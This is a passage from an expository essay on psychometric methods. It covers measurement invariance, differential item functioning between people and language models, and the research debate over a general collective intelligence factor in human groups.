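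Researchers disagree about whether to call such training contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the term even when developers train this way openly, because the practice undermines the claim that a model can learn a new task from a few examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it "not a malpractice" but show that it distorts comparisons. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computation. Once the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend.

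Whether the practice matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model can solve new matrices, the practice is legitimate learning, just as a person who has practised matrices really is better at them. But the practice undermines the claim that the model reasons as well as a person with the same score, because nobody in the norm group had worked through thousands of similar puzzles. In people, gains from coaching were weak evidence of general ability, and there is no obvious reason to interpret a model's gains more generously.

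Spiesberger and colleagues mention the possible reply that developers could train models on every common task and stop worrying about unfamiliar ones. That may be good enough for users whose work consists of common tasks. It also makes reasoning ability harder to test, because the tester needs a type of problem that the developers didn't think to include. Once that test becomes well known, developers can include it in the next model's training.

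## Testing whether a test measures the same thing in two kinds of taker

A person and a language model can get the same score on items that neither has seen and still differ in ability, because the test may be easier for one of them for reasons unrelated to that ability. Measurement invariance rules this out. In William Meredith's definition, which Sühr and colleagues use, a test is invariant if takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever population they come from. The populations can still score differently, just as a tape measure works the same way for children and adults although adults are taller.

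Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, cite a review which found that very few studies comparing countries or other populations test for invariance first. They warn that without invariance, groups can get equal scores despite a real difference between them, or different scores when there is none.

### One score, two abilities

The usual check starts from the equation behind factor analysis:

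x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x is the list of a taker's scores on the tests in a battery, and η (eta) is the taker's ability, which can't be observed directly. Λ (lambda) contains the loadings, in this case how many points each score rises when ability rises by one unit. τ (tau) contains the intercepts, which are the expected scores of a taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the scores, including luck, and averages zero.

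Suppose Anna's matrix test has a loading of 2 for both people and models, but an intercept of 10 for people and 13 for models. Both populations average 16 points. The average ability is then (16 − 10) / 2 = 3 for people and (16 − 13) / 2 = 1.5 for models. The models' intercept might be three points higher because of a clue in the answer options that people overlook. A tester who applied the human intercept to the models would overestimate their average ability by 1.5 units.

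When loadings differ between two kinds of taker, the same score gap corresponds to different gaps in ability. If the loading were 1 for models and 2 for people, a 2-point score gap would correspond to 2 units of ability between two models but only 1 between two people.

The tester can't detect the three-point bonus from the matrix test alone, because the models' ability and intercept are both unknown, but a battery of tests might make it detectable. Suppose the tester adds a number-series test and a verbal analogies test, each with an intercept of 10 and a loading of 2 in both populations. People average 16 on all three tests, while models average 16 on the matrices and 13 on each of the new tests. A difference in ability should affect all three tests, so the models' matrix average looks out of line with their other two.

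Even this conclusion assumes that the explanation requiring fewer differences between the populations is correct, which is usual among analysts but not always right. The averages would be the same if the models had an ability of 3 and lost three points on both of the new tests for some unrelated reason. If the models gained three points on every test, an analyst using this method would attribute the whole gain to ability and find no problem. The tester therefore needs other evidence that at least part of the battery can be trusted, such as an experiment that removes the suspected clue.

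### The four levels of invariance

The most popular method is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. Analysts fit the equation to both populations at once, then require more and more of it to be the same in both. Leitgöb and colleagues describe four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both populations | What the tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
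| Configural | Which tests depend on which factor | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the ability relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability as well |
| Strict | Also the error variances (the spread of ε) | The same as at the scalar level |

According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, if configural invariance fails, either the tests measure different constructs in the two populations or different sets of items measure the same construct. A digit-repetition subtest could easily cause such a failure. In the 2024 Wechsler study, all ten models repeated nine digits, so the subtest's scores didn't vary in that sample and it couldn't load on any factor.

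With metric invariance, a unit of ability is the same size in both populations. A tester could then compare how many extra points on a programming exam go with an extra unit of reasoning in models and in people. But the tester still couldn't say which population reasons better, because the intercepts might differ, as they did for the matrices.

Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. An IQ expresses a taker's distance from the human average, so anyone who reads a model's IQ as its reasoning ability assumes at least this level of invariance. Lin treats it as the minimum for direct comparisons of human and model scores. When answers fall into ordered categories, such as wrong and right, thresholds replace intercepts. A threshold is the point on the underlying scale at which the answer changes from one category to the next.

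Most studies don't test strict invariance, because comparisons of average ability don't depend on it. But it does matter for how precise a single score is. The band of 106 to 124 around Anna's IQ reflects how much chance affects people's scores, and a model whose answers vary more from run to run would need a wider band.

Forcing parameters to be equal always makes the fit somewhat worse, so analysts must decide how much worse is too much. A chi-square difference test checks whether the change is larger than chance would explain, but with a large sample it can lead them to reject invariance over trivial differences. Many analysts therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much better the model fits than one in which the tests are all unrelated. A common rule is that the CFI shouldn't fall by more than about 0.01 from one level to the next. If it goes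 from 0.962 at the configural level to 0.957 at the metric level and 0.921 at the scalar level, the rule supports treating the loadings as equal but not the intercepts.

The rule is only a convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a children's dental questionnaire, applies similar limits to two other measures of fit and notes that researchers have not agreed on the best measures or cut-offs. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting such alternatives to chi-square tended to reach higher levels of invariance. A tester should therefore choose the criteria before seeing the results.

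When full invariance fails, researchers often settle for partial invariance, which Putnick and Bornstein found in about a third of the reported invariance tests. The usual minimum is two tests or items with equal loadings and intercepts. In the example, the number series and the analogies would meet that minimum, so the tester could let the matrices have a different intercept in each population. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this practice insufficient, while more recent simulations support it under various conditions.

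Partial invariance seems riskier when comparing people with models than when comparing people in two countries. If only two of ten tests relate to ability in the same way in both groups, the whole comparison depends on those two, and a flaw shared by both tests would go unnoticed. The tester should at least name the two tests and check whether the conclusion changes when other tests replace them.

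### Items that work differently for different takers

The same problem can affect a single item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when takers from two populations have the same ability but different chances of getting it right. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for language models. In the simplest item response model, a person with an ability of 0 has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and a language model with the same ability has a 27 percent chance. At an ability of 1, the chances are 73 and 50 percent.

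This is uniform DIF, because the item is harder for models at every level of ability. It corresponds to unequal intercepts. DIF is non-uniform when the item separates able takers from less able ones better in one population than in the other, which corresponds to unequal loadings. If ability counts for only a quarter as much in models, an item of difficulty 0 is harder for strong models than for equally able people, and easier for weak models. At an ability of 2, a person has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly and a model has a 62 percent chance. At an ability of −2, the person's chance is 12 percent and the model's is 38 percent.

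To find such items, analysts first match the takers on ability, often by their total score. If 80 percent of the people who got 20 of the 30 matrices right solved item 12, but only 30 percent of the models with the same total did, analysts would examine item 12 more closely. Matching works poorly if many items have DIF, because the total score is then misleading too.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses DIF to compare six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with human learners on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the flagged items. One aim was to find where the exams were most vulnerable to students who use AI, and DIF suits that purpose well. But six chatbots from three companies are a very small sample for conclusions about language models in general.

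Translating a test can cause DIF even when all the takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English test items with their translations. On MGSM, a school mathematics test, an average of 48.3 percent of items showed significant DIF relative to English. Their difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 units, enough to change a 50 percent chance of success to 24 or 76 percent. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the share of items with significant DIF averaged 31.8 percent and reached 69 percent in Swahili. Since a change of language affects so many items for models, a change from people to models probably affects more than a few.

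Groups could also show DIF. On some puzzles, everybody accepts the correct answer as soon as one member finds it, while on others a member who is correct may fail to persuade the rest. Compared with individuals with the same total score, groups would probably do better on the first kind and worse on the second.

A good item can show DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which analysed 42,180 items from American school tests, concludes that many of the words associated with DIF reflect small topics that the test was meant to cover. Suppose models do unexpectedly badly on the geometry items in a mathematics test that is meant to cover geometry. Removing those items would hide a real weakness, unless the models failed only because the diagrams were blurry, in which case the items should be removed.

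### Which population a language model belongs to

We can't calculate how strongly vocabulary correlates with matrices from Anna's scores on ten tests, because that requires scores from many people who differ from one another. A factor structure therefore describes a population, not a single taker. Before comparing the structure in people with the structure in language models, a tester has to decide what counts as a sample of language models, which Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem.

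The closest counterpart to a sample of people is a set of different models that each take the battery. A general factor would then mean that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others. It would reflect differences in the models' size, their training text and any later training.

Many models descend from the same few originals, so their scores are not independent. Suppose a researcher tests 60 models, 20 descended from each of three originals, and models with the same original score almost identically. The sample then contains little more information than three models would. Two unrelated tests will correlate above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 41 percent of the time with three independent takers, but almost never with 60.

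Specialised training can also make a test work differently from one model to another. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training that raises a model's accuracy by ten percentage points in one subject adds about 176 right answers if the subject is law but only about 30 if it is chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence, and conclude that testers can't assume invariance even among language models.

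Some researchers instead prompt one model to take on many personas, such as a retired nurse or a young engineer. A factor then describes how the model's answers change with the persona. On an ability test, a model told to answer as a weak student may get items wrong that it could solve. If its algebra and vocabulary scores fall together, we learn that it associates the two weaknesses, but we learn little about its own abilities.

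Researchers also can't easily tell exactly what differs between personas. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that giving a persona's age as 65 in the prompt may also introduce assumptions about retirement, health and income. In their personality study, no comparison between people and personas reached metric invariance. The results also depend on the choice of personas. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) found ten personality factors in one simulated population and eight in another.

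The easiest sample to collect is one model run many times with the same prompt. The runs differ because the software picks each word partly at random, so a factor would mean that runs that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. This is more like the difference between one person's good and bad days than the difference between two people.

Sühr and colleagues used runs of this kind when they found that a personality item had a much lower loading in GPT-4 than in people. They had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also compared differences between runs of one model with differences between people, so the loadings might disagree even if the questionnaire worked equally well across different models.

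More runs of the same model wouldn't solve this, because they would show a lot about that model but not how models differ. Lin warns against treating repeated answers from one model as independent observations, which makes results look more certain than they are.

To show that models have the ability a test measures in people, a tester should probably use many separately trained models, because the factor found in human scores describes differences between takers. Lin considers invariance not applicable to a study that only characterises a single model. The tester can still report how well that model did, but would need evidence from a population of similar models to place it on the human scale of ability.

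### Differences between takers and processes within one

Even a good sample shows only how its members differ. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their test scores, but that the standard model doesn't describe anything that happens inside one person. When Einstein continues a number series, he perceives the numbers, remembers facts about addition and tries out rules. Intelligence is a concept for explaining why he scores higher than someone else, not one of these steps.

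They contrasted intelligence with height. Platform shoes let a person reach the same shelf as someone taller, so a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Nobody had shown the same for intelligence. They also described simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person followed a different model, some with one factor and others with two or more. When the researchers analysed the differences between these people at one point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even though most of them had a different structure.

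Weinberger objected on philosophical grounds in 2015 that a factor can't be a cause unless it is a cause within each person. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with clearly spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of these models.

If fifty independent models produced a general factor with the same loadings as in people, it would show that models differ from one another in a similar pattern to people, but not that any of them solves matrices the way Anna does. To find that out, researchers would have to study how a particular model arrives at its answers, for example by altering items or examining its internals.

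### From people to groups of people

A related problem is that a factor found among individuals need not reappear among the groups they form. It does reappear if a tester puts people into groups at random and averages the members' solo scores, because any two tests will then correlate about as strongly among the groups as among the people.

If the groups aren't random, the correlation can even change sign. Within each class at a school, students who are good at Latin may also be good at algebra. But if some classes spend more hours on Latin and fewer on algebra, the classes with the best Latin averages may have the worst algebra averages.

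When people work on a task together, the result also depends on how the task combines their efforts. Suppose one ability completely determines how well a person does on two tasks, so the tasks correlate perfectly among individuals. Now suppose people work in random groups of three. The first task is a puzzle whose answer is obvious once someone finds it, so each group does as well as its best member. The second is an assembly line, so each group does as well as its weakest member. If the ability follows a bell curve, the correlation between the tasks falls to about 0.29 among the groups.

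Conversely, a general factor can appear among groups when there is none among people. Suppose people's skills at different tasks are unrelated, but some groups listen to whichever member knows most and others don't. The groups that listen will do better on every task, and this difference between groups produces the general factor.

For ordinary data on students in classes, Leitgöb and colleagues explain when a test has the same factor structure for class averages as for students. The analyst splits each student's score into the class average and the student's distance from it. If the loadings are the same in every class, the loadings for class averages equal those for students. If the intercepts are also the same, class averages differ only because the classes differ in the underlying ability.

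A tester can't do this with a group that hands in a single answer sheet, because the members have no scores of their own. The tester could instead give the same battery to people working alone and to groups, and treat them as two populations, but this takes a lot of people. A rough guideline for two-level analyses is at least 30 or 50 classes, and 50 groups of four would need 200 people to produce 50 sets of scores.

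### What a passed or failed test leaves open

With few takers, a test of invariance may pass because it can't detect a difference. If two tests correlate at 0.56 among 25 independent models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.78. Factor loadings based on such correlations could differ greatly from the human loadings, yet the difference might not be statistically significant. The uncertainty is larger if several of the models derive from the same base model.

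Even a convincing pass in a large sample would not show that the same cause produces the scores in both kinds of taker. In people, Thomson's sampling model and a single general ability give the same correlations, and something else could produce them in models, such as the amount of computation used in training. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden note that coin tosses, scored as answers to test items, fit the basic item response model perfectly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) likewise argues that good statistics don't tell us what, if anything, a language model's score refers to in the model.

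A failed invariance test doesn't prove that models are unlike people in some deep way, since human populations often fail these tests when researchers compare them with one another. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) cites those failures to dismiss invariance as "both trivial and irrelevant" for judging a model's ability to simulate personalities. But when a test fails between two countries, careful researchers stop comparing the countries' averages or repair the comparison first. The frequent failures among people are a reason to expect failures with models too, so the check is still needed.

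### When only performance matters

These tests are unnecessary if a developer claims only that the model would do as well on new matrices, since a customer who needs matrices solved has no reason to care about intercepts.

The reply fails when somebody uses the score to compare how well the model and people reason. Suppose a customer has another task that depends on the same ability, with an intercept of 10 and a loading of 2 for both people and models. The people who averaged 16 on the matrices will average 16 on this task too, but the models that matched them will average only 13. The customer could discover this by trying the models on the new task instead of testing for invariance, which is probably the better use of time for a single job. But the three-point bonus matters if the customer expects the matrix score to predict how models will compare with people on tasks that nobody has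 tried yet.

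## Whether a battery given to groups yields one general factor

If groups have something like general intelligence, those that solve matrix puzzles well should also tend to plan, negotiate and brainstorm better than other groups. To test this, researchers need to score many groups on many tasks, then apply the same factor analysis that yields g from individuals' scores.

### Two studies of 192 groups

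In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks and named the factor c by analogy with g.

In Study 1, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each person first took an intelligence test. The groups then solved matrix puzzles much like Anna's, brainstormed, made a joint moral judgment, planned a shopping trip in which the members wanted different things, and typed a difficult text together into a shared online document. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer. This game was the criterion, so its score was not used to calculate the factor.

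All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores and the next for 18 percent. A group's score on c correlated 0.52 with its result at checkers. Checkers also correlated with each of the five tasks, from 0.17 for brainstorming to 0.44 for typing. The checkers results are probably the best evidence for a general factor in Study 1, because nobody had fitted the factor to them.

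Study 2 used 152 groups of two to five people. The first factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation and the second for 20 percent. Some of the groups did five more tasks, and the results for all ten tasks also fitted a single factor. The criterion this time was an architectural design problem, and c again predicted how well groups did on it.

Woolley and colleagues then looked for what the high-scoring groups had in common. Across both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, and 0.23 with the proportion of women, apparently in large part because women did better on the eyes test. In the groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, c was lower when a few people did most of the talking. Cohesion, motivation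 and satisfaction did not predict c.

### What 43 percent shows

To judge whether they had found the counterpart of g, Woolley and colleagues compared their results with those from individual tests, where the first factor generally accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation and later factors for much less. They described this only as the usual pattern in people, but others, including Graf, Gimpel and Barlow in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, have since used it as a standard that a battery has to meet.

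A standard of 30 percent is very low for a battery of five tasks. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + 4r) / 5 of the variation. With r = 0.28 that is 42 percent, so the 43 percent in Study 1 adds almost no information beyond the average correlation. An r of only 0.125 is enough to reach 30 percent, although two tasks with that correlation share less than 2 percent of their variation.

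If five tasks were unrelated, the first component would still explain 20 percent of the variance in a very large sample. It would explain more in a small sample, where some correlations are positive by chance. Woolley and colleagues compared their factors with those from random data. By their figures, chance alone could produce a first component worth 1.38 tasks, or 28 percent of the variance. Their first component explained 43 percent, which is clearly above that level, while a result of 30 percent would have been barely above it.

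Many researchers also look for a first factor at least twice as large as the second. Both studies found one, but this doesn't show that the factor is general either. Suppose three of the five tasks correlate 0.5 with one another, while the other two are uncorrelated with every other task. The first component then accounts for 40 percent of the variance and the second for 20. A one-factor model fits these data perfectly, because it can give the two unrelated tasks loadings of zero. The battery therefore passes every check, even though the factor covers only three of its tasks.

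To see how general a factor is, we have to look at the tasks one by one. Fitting a single factor to the ten correlations published for Study 1 gives roughly these loadings:

| Task | Average correlation with the other four | Loading | Variation that goes with the factor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.36 | 0.72 | 52 |
| Typing | 0.33 | 0.69 | 48 |
| Shopping plan | 0.30 | 0.57 | 32 |
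| Moral judgment | 0.21 | 0.36 | 13 |
| Brainstorming | 0.19 | 0.32 | 10 |

The last column averages 31 percent, the figure Woolley and colleagues give when they count only the variation that the tasks share. The factor depends mainly on the matrices, the typing and the shopping plan. With 40 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, and only the three correlations among those tasks do. Groups averaged 28 ideas in the brainstorming task. A group one standard deviation above average on the factor would be expected to produce about 32, so a group's position on the factor predicts little about how well it brainstorms.

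### Tasks chosen by the kind of cooperation they need

Test publishers usually build a battery for individuals from tests of known reliability, each meant to measure a particular ability. Woolley and colleagues instead took tasks from all four quadrants of a scheme that the social psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984, which sorts group tasks by the kind of coordination they need. The quadrants are generating ideas, choosing an answer, negotiating, and carrying out a plan.

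This was a sensible way to study a group's performance on "a wide variety of tasks". It was also a more demanding trial than a battery of reasoning tests, whose scores might correlate simply because some groups have cleverer members. But it makes the factor harder to interpret.

Of the five tasks in Study 1, only the matrices have a long history as an ability test. Typing has nearly as high a loading, and few people would call it a test of intelligence. Groups might do well on matrices, typing and shopping plans because they reason well together, or because they divide up work quickly, read English fluently or are used to shared documents. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who took a factor for skill with words until a block-building test loaded on it, and it would be easy to make the same kind of mistake here.

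It is also unclear how strong the factor would be if the tasks were more reliable. Chance errors in scoring pull correlations towards zero. The observed correlation between two tests is the correlation between error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If two group tasks each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to an error-free correlation of 0.56, which would make c look much more like g. If their reliabilities were 0.9, it would correspond to only 0.31. Researchers could estimate the reliabilities by giving each group two versions of every task, preferably on different days. Testing on a second day would also help to separate lasting differences between groups from temporary ones, such as those caused by a member's headache.

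### Three objections from 2017

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six published samples, including groups from the original team, and concluded that the support for c was insufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to each of their objections in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

Credé and Howardson object that the factor accounts for little of the variation on many of the tasks. Some correlations in the six samples were close to zero, and a few were negative. Woolley, Kim and Malone reply that their critics misinterpreted this evidence. A general factor doesn't need a high loading on every test, and researchers don't reject g because one subtest in a battery for individuals barely correlates with the rest. But individuals have taken so many different tests that researchers can usually tell a weak test from a weak factor.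 With only five or so tasks per sample, two weak ones are a large part of the evidence. The objection therefore seems right about the claim that c covers a wide variety of tasks, though a narrower factor could still exist.

Their second objection is that some groups seemed not to be trying, or perhaps had misunderstood the instructions. A few such groups can make a general factor appear where there is none. Suppose five tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, and the first component will account for 41 percent of the variation. These figures are very close to those of Study 1.

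The worry seems reasonable given the published scores from Study 1. The groups solved 11 matrices on average, with a standard deviation of 3, but one group solved only 2. The lowest score on the shopping task was below zero, also about three standard deviations under the average. If the same group got both of these low scores, it alone contributed about 0.23 of the 0.38 correlation between the two tasks. The scores may just as well have come from different groups, and then this calculation doesn't apply.

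Woolley, Kim and Malone maintain that the data do not support an explanation by low effort. The 2010 finding that motivation didn't predict c supports this, although motivated people can still misread the instructions. A simple check would be to exclude groups with implausibly low scores and see whether the correlations remain. There is also disagreement about whether low effort counts as part of a group's ability. In an individual test, it is construct-irrelevant variance, but one could argue that a group that can't keep its members working really is worse at most tasks. In that case, c would partly measure discipline, and "collective intelligence" would be a misleading name for it.

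The third objection is that people are nested in groups, so differences between people can look like differences between groups. If a group's typing score is roughly the sum of what its members type, and its brainstorming score is the sum of their ideas, a group with three quick and fluent members will do well at both even if they never speak. Credé and Howardson showed in simulations that separating out the individual members' contributions can remove most of the shared variation between groups.

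Even if this objection is right, the correlations between group scores are real, and researchers can still use them to predict how the same group will do on similar tasks. But the objection challenges the 2010 paper's stronger claim that c belongs to the group as a whole and not only to its members.

Woolley, Kim and Malone reply that the members' abilities did not inflate the correlations. Study 1 supports this for intelligence as they measured it. Matrices and typing correlated 0.50 across groups, and still correlated 0.48 after adjustment for the members' average intelligence. But the adjustment removes only what one intelligence test measured. It does not remove the effects of other ways the members may have differed, such as typing speed, fluency in English or conscientiousness.

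So the reply is fairly convincing on measured intelligence, less convincing on effort, and least convincing on the weak loadings. Both sides agreed that measures of collective intelligence needed to improve.

### Groups that worked by chat

In 2016, a year before that exchange began, Barlow and Dennis reported that they could not find the factor in groups that communicated by computer. They describe the experiment in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). 324 people in 86 groups of three to five used Gmail's chat to work on four tasks: brainstorming, choosing among alternatives, negotiating, and a more complex task that needed a bit of all three.

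The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and every correlation was either nonsignificant or significantly negative. No combination of three or more tasks produced a single factor. With 86 groups, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of −0.05 runs from about −0.26 to 0.16, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the 2010 result.

A common objection is that the three simpler tasks were poor measures. None had an established record as an ability test, and unreliable scoring could have hidden a real factor. Barlow and Dennis had partly addressed this before the main study by giving the tasks to 91 people working alone, and a factor emerged. It correlated 0.318 with a well-known intelligence test. They concluded that the tasks measured individual intelligence well, which is too generous, since a correlation that size means only about 10 percent of the variation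 is shared. Still, the tasks evidently had something in common when one person did all of them.

Unreliable scoring also can't explain the negative correlations, because it only pulls correlations towards zero. There may have been a real trade-off, since groups that argued every point thoroughly might have made better choices but had less time for ideas. The objection therefore weakens this study as evidence against every form of c, but the results still count against the claim that c appears across group tasks in general. The same objection would apply to the 2010 studies, since most of their tasks also had no record as ability tests.

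Barlow and Dennis suggest that the 2010 factor was the ability to work well face to face. But Woolley's team has found a factor in online groups too. In its follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), scores on the eyes test predicted collective intelligence equally well online and in person. Barlow and Dennis's result therefore seems more likely to be due to the choice of tasks, or something about working in plain text chat, than to the lack of face-to-face contact.

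### Pooling the studies

Pooling the studies should help, since most of them are small, but two attempts gave opposite results.

Graf and colleagues combined 13 studies with 745 teams and sorted the tasks by McGrath's types. The pooled correlations between task types ranged from −0.17 (between generating ideas and solving problems with correct answers) to 0.17 (between generating ideas and carrying out a task) and averaged about zero. A one-factor model fitted badly. The best solution had three factors of similar size, which they called creativity, conflict resolution and execution. But each factor depended almost entirely on one type of task, so the three-factor solution shows little more than that the task types were unrelated.

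The average of zero is puzzling. Of the 745 teams, 424 came from studies by Woolley and her collaborators. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.27 across 22 of their studies. If the 424 teams were typical of that work, the other 321 would need an average correlation of about −0.36 for a plain weighted average to be zero. Even Barlow and Dennis's chat groups did not come close to that. The result is probably due largely to how Graf and colleagues adjusted for whether teams met in person or online, so it is weak evidence that the true average is zero.

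The 2021 analysis has the opposite weakness. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that it included only studies that used the research team's own online battery and left out work by other researchers, most of which disagreed. The analysis is good evidence that groups' scores on this battery share a factor, but it can't show that their scores on other researchers' batteries would too.

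Rowe and colleagues also describe a later analysis by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that may reconcile some of these results. It found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning, but several for tasks that required creativity, planning or resolving conflicts. Study 1 fits this pattern only roughly. The matrices had the highest loading, and brainstorming and moral judgment had the lowest, but planning a shopping trip also had a fairly high loading.

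### One factor, two or three

Rowe and colleagues responded to the complaint about unvalidated tasks by giving groups mostly established ability tests. Their 85 students, in 29 groups, took two vocabulary tests and a set of matrices, brainstormed, and answered questions about a short film. The average correlation between the tests was 0.26, similar to the 2010 result. Rowe and colleagues preferred a model with two factors, one for the vocabulary tests and one for the rest, a split that resembles the distinction between comprehension-knowledge and fluid reasoning in individuals.

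The evidence for the second factor is weak. The chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, was 10.25 for the one-factor model and 6.93 for the two-factor model. The difference of 3.32 is below the 3.84 needed for significance, and neither model fitted well by the usual standards. It is also unsurprising that two vocabulary tests correlated. Twenty-nine groups are too few to choose between the models, so the main lesson may be that using a battery of better tests did not noticeably raise the correlations between group scores.

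Woolley's own team has also moved away from the simplest version of c. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, November 2025) reported strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, collective attention and collective reasoning. The factors come from a theory in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*. Roughly, a group needs to keep track of what its members know, direct their efforts to the right things, and reach decisions together.

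In a hierarchical model, each task depends on one component, such as memory or reasoning, and the components depend on a general factor, c. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.7 on its component, and every component has a loading of 0.7 on c. Two memory tasks will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A memory task and a reasoning task are connected only through c, so they will correlate at 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. A single factor can't reproduce both correlations if the battery has several tasks for each component, but it will fit quite well if there is only one task for each. This may be why small batteries so often seemed to show one factor.

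The meaning of a single c score depends on the mix of tasks in the battery. If a battery contains four reasoning tasks and one memory task, its c score will mostly reflect reasoning. A group that reasons very well but loses track of who knows what could get the same score as a group that is average at both, though the two groups would do well at different jobs. To predict how well a team will do its work, a consultant would need to know which abilities the work depends on and report a score for each.

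It also makes the general factor harder to confirm. Three components have only three correlations between them, and three positive correlations will nearly always fit a single factor, as with the three tests in the first section. A model with c above the components therefore fits the data no better than one in which memory, attention and reasoning are just correlated. Kommol and colleagues found that their model explained the data better than other plausible ones, but comparing fit can't show that c is better than three correlated components. The case for c depends on how strongly the components correlate and on whether c predicts anything that they don't.

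The reanalysis covers 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies, the same totals as in the 2021 analysis, so it is best read as a second interpretation of the same evidence by much the same team. Researchers increasingly agree that one factor isn't enough, but they don't agree on what the others are, and the factors' names are provisional. Graf and colleagues divided group performance into creativity, conflict resolution and execution, while Rowe and colleagues divided it into fluid and crystallised ability.

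The three-factor model fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. In the 2010 studies, researchers formed groups at random for a single session. If the components develop only as a group gains experience, a battery may measure different things in new and established groups, and a tester would have to check for invariance between the two before comparing their scores.

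A better test of c would need at least four components, so that a general factor could fail to fit. It would also need several reliable tasks for each component and a few hundred groups, ideally tested twice by researchers who did not help design the battery.

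## Whether the group factor is more than the members' ability

A general factor in group scores might only reflect how clever the members are. Groups whose members reason well would do better on most tasks, so the scores would correlate even if working together added nothing. Woolley and colleagues argued in 2010 that the general factor, c, was more than this, because it correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence and still predicted how groups did on tasks outside the battery. Other researchers have since disputed both findings.

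### Three samples that pointed to IQ

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published the strongest challenge in 2017. They tested 26 groups in Britain, 40 in India and another 40 in Britain, 312 people in all. Every pair of tasks correlated positively in all three samples, so they found a general factor. But they attributed about 80 percent of the differences in group scores to the members' IQs, whereas the 2010 correlation of 0.15 would correspond to about 2 percent.

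*Smart groups of smart people* then combined its second and third samples in a structural equation model, which estimates how unobserved factors relate to each other after removing the effects of chance and of individual tests. According to an online summary of the paper, the share of c explained by members' IQ then rose to effectively 100 percent. Members' skill at reading emotions, which had predicted c in 2010, affected only a word-completion task.

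The 100 percent figure applies only to what the tasks have in common. According to Rowe et al. (2021), the factor accounted for an average of 37 percent of the variation in scores on a task in these two samples. Even if IQ completely determines the factor, almost two thirds of the variation on a typical task comes from something else, so a manager who knew the members' IQs would still be unsure how well the group would do at any one job.

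Reviewers objected that the samples were too small, but Bates and Gupta disagreed. The objection is partly justified for their negative findings, because a sample of 40 groups has only a 37 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the correlation found in 2010 between c and the emotion-reading test. The objection is weaker for the link with IQ, because a correlation of about 0.9 would be obvious even in 40 groups.

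The choice of tasks matters more. The strongest correlations in these studies were between tests known to depend heavily on g. For example, groups' scores for filling in missing letters correlated 0.80 with their scores for word fluency and 0.64 with their scores for matrices. Members' IQs should explain more of the variation in groups' scores on a battery of such tests than on one made up mainly of typing and shopping plans.

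### Nineteen samples together

The 2021 review by Rowe et al. covers 14 studies with 19 independent samples and 1,359 groups. Woolley or her collaborators produced 12 of the samples, and other researchers produced the other seven. Every attempt by Woolley's team to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part.

This is less damning than it looks, because "in part" covers very different results. Bates and Gupta reproduced the factor and disputed only where it came from. In five of the seven independent samples, all the correlations between tasks were positive. Across the 12 samples with published correlations, 163 of 171 were positive, though most were below 0.30. The exceptions came mainly from Barlow's research, including the chat groups he and Dennis studied.

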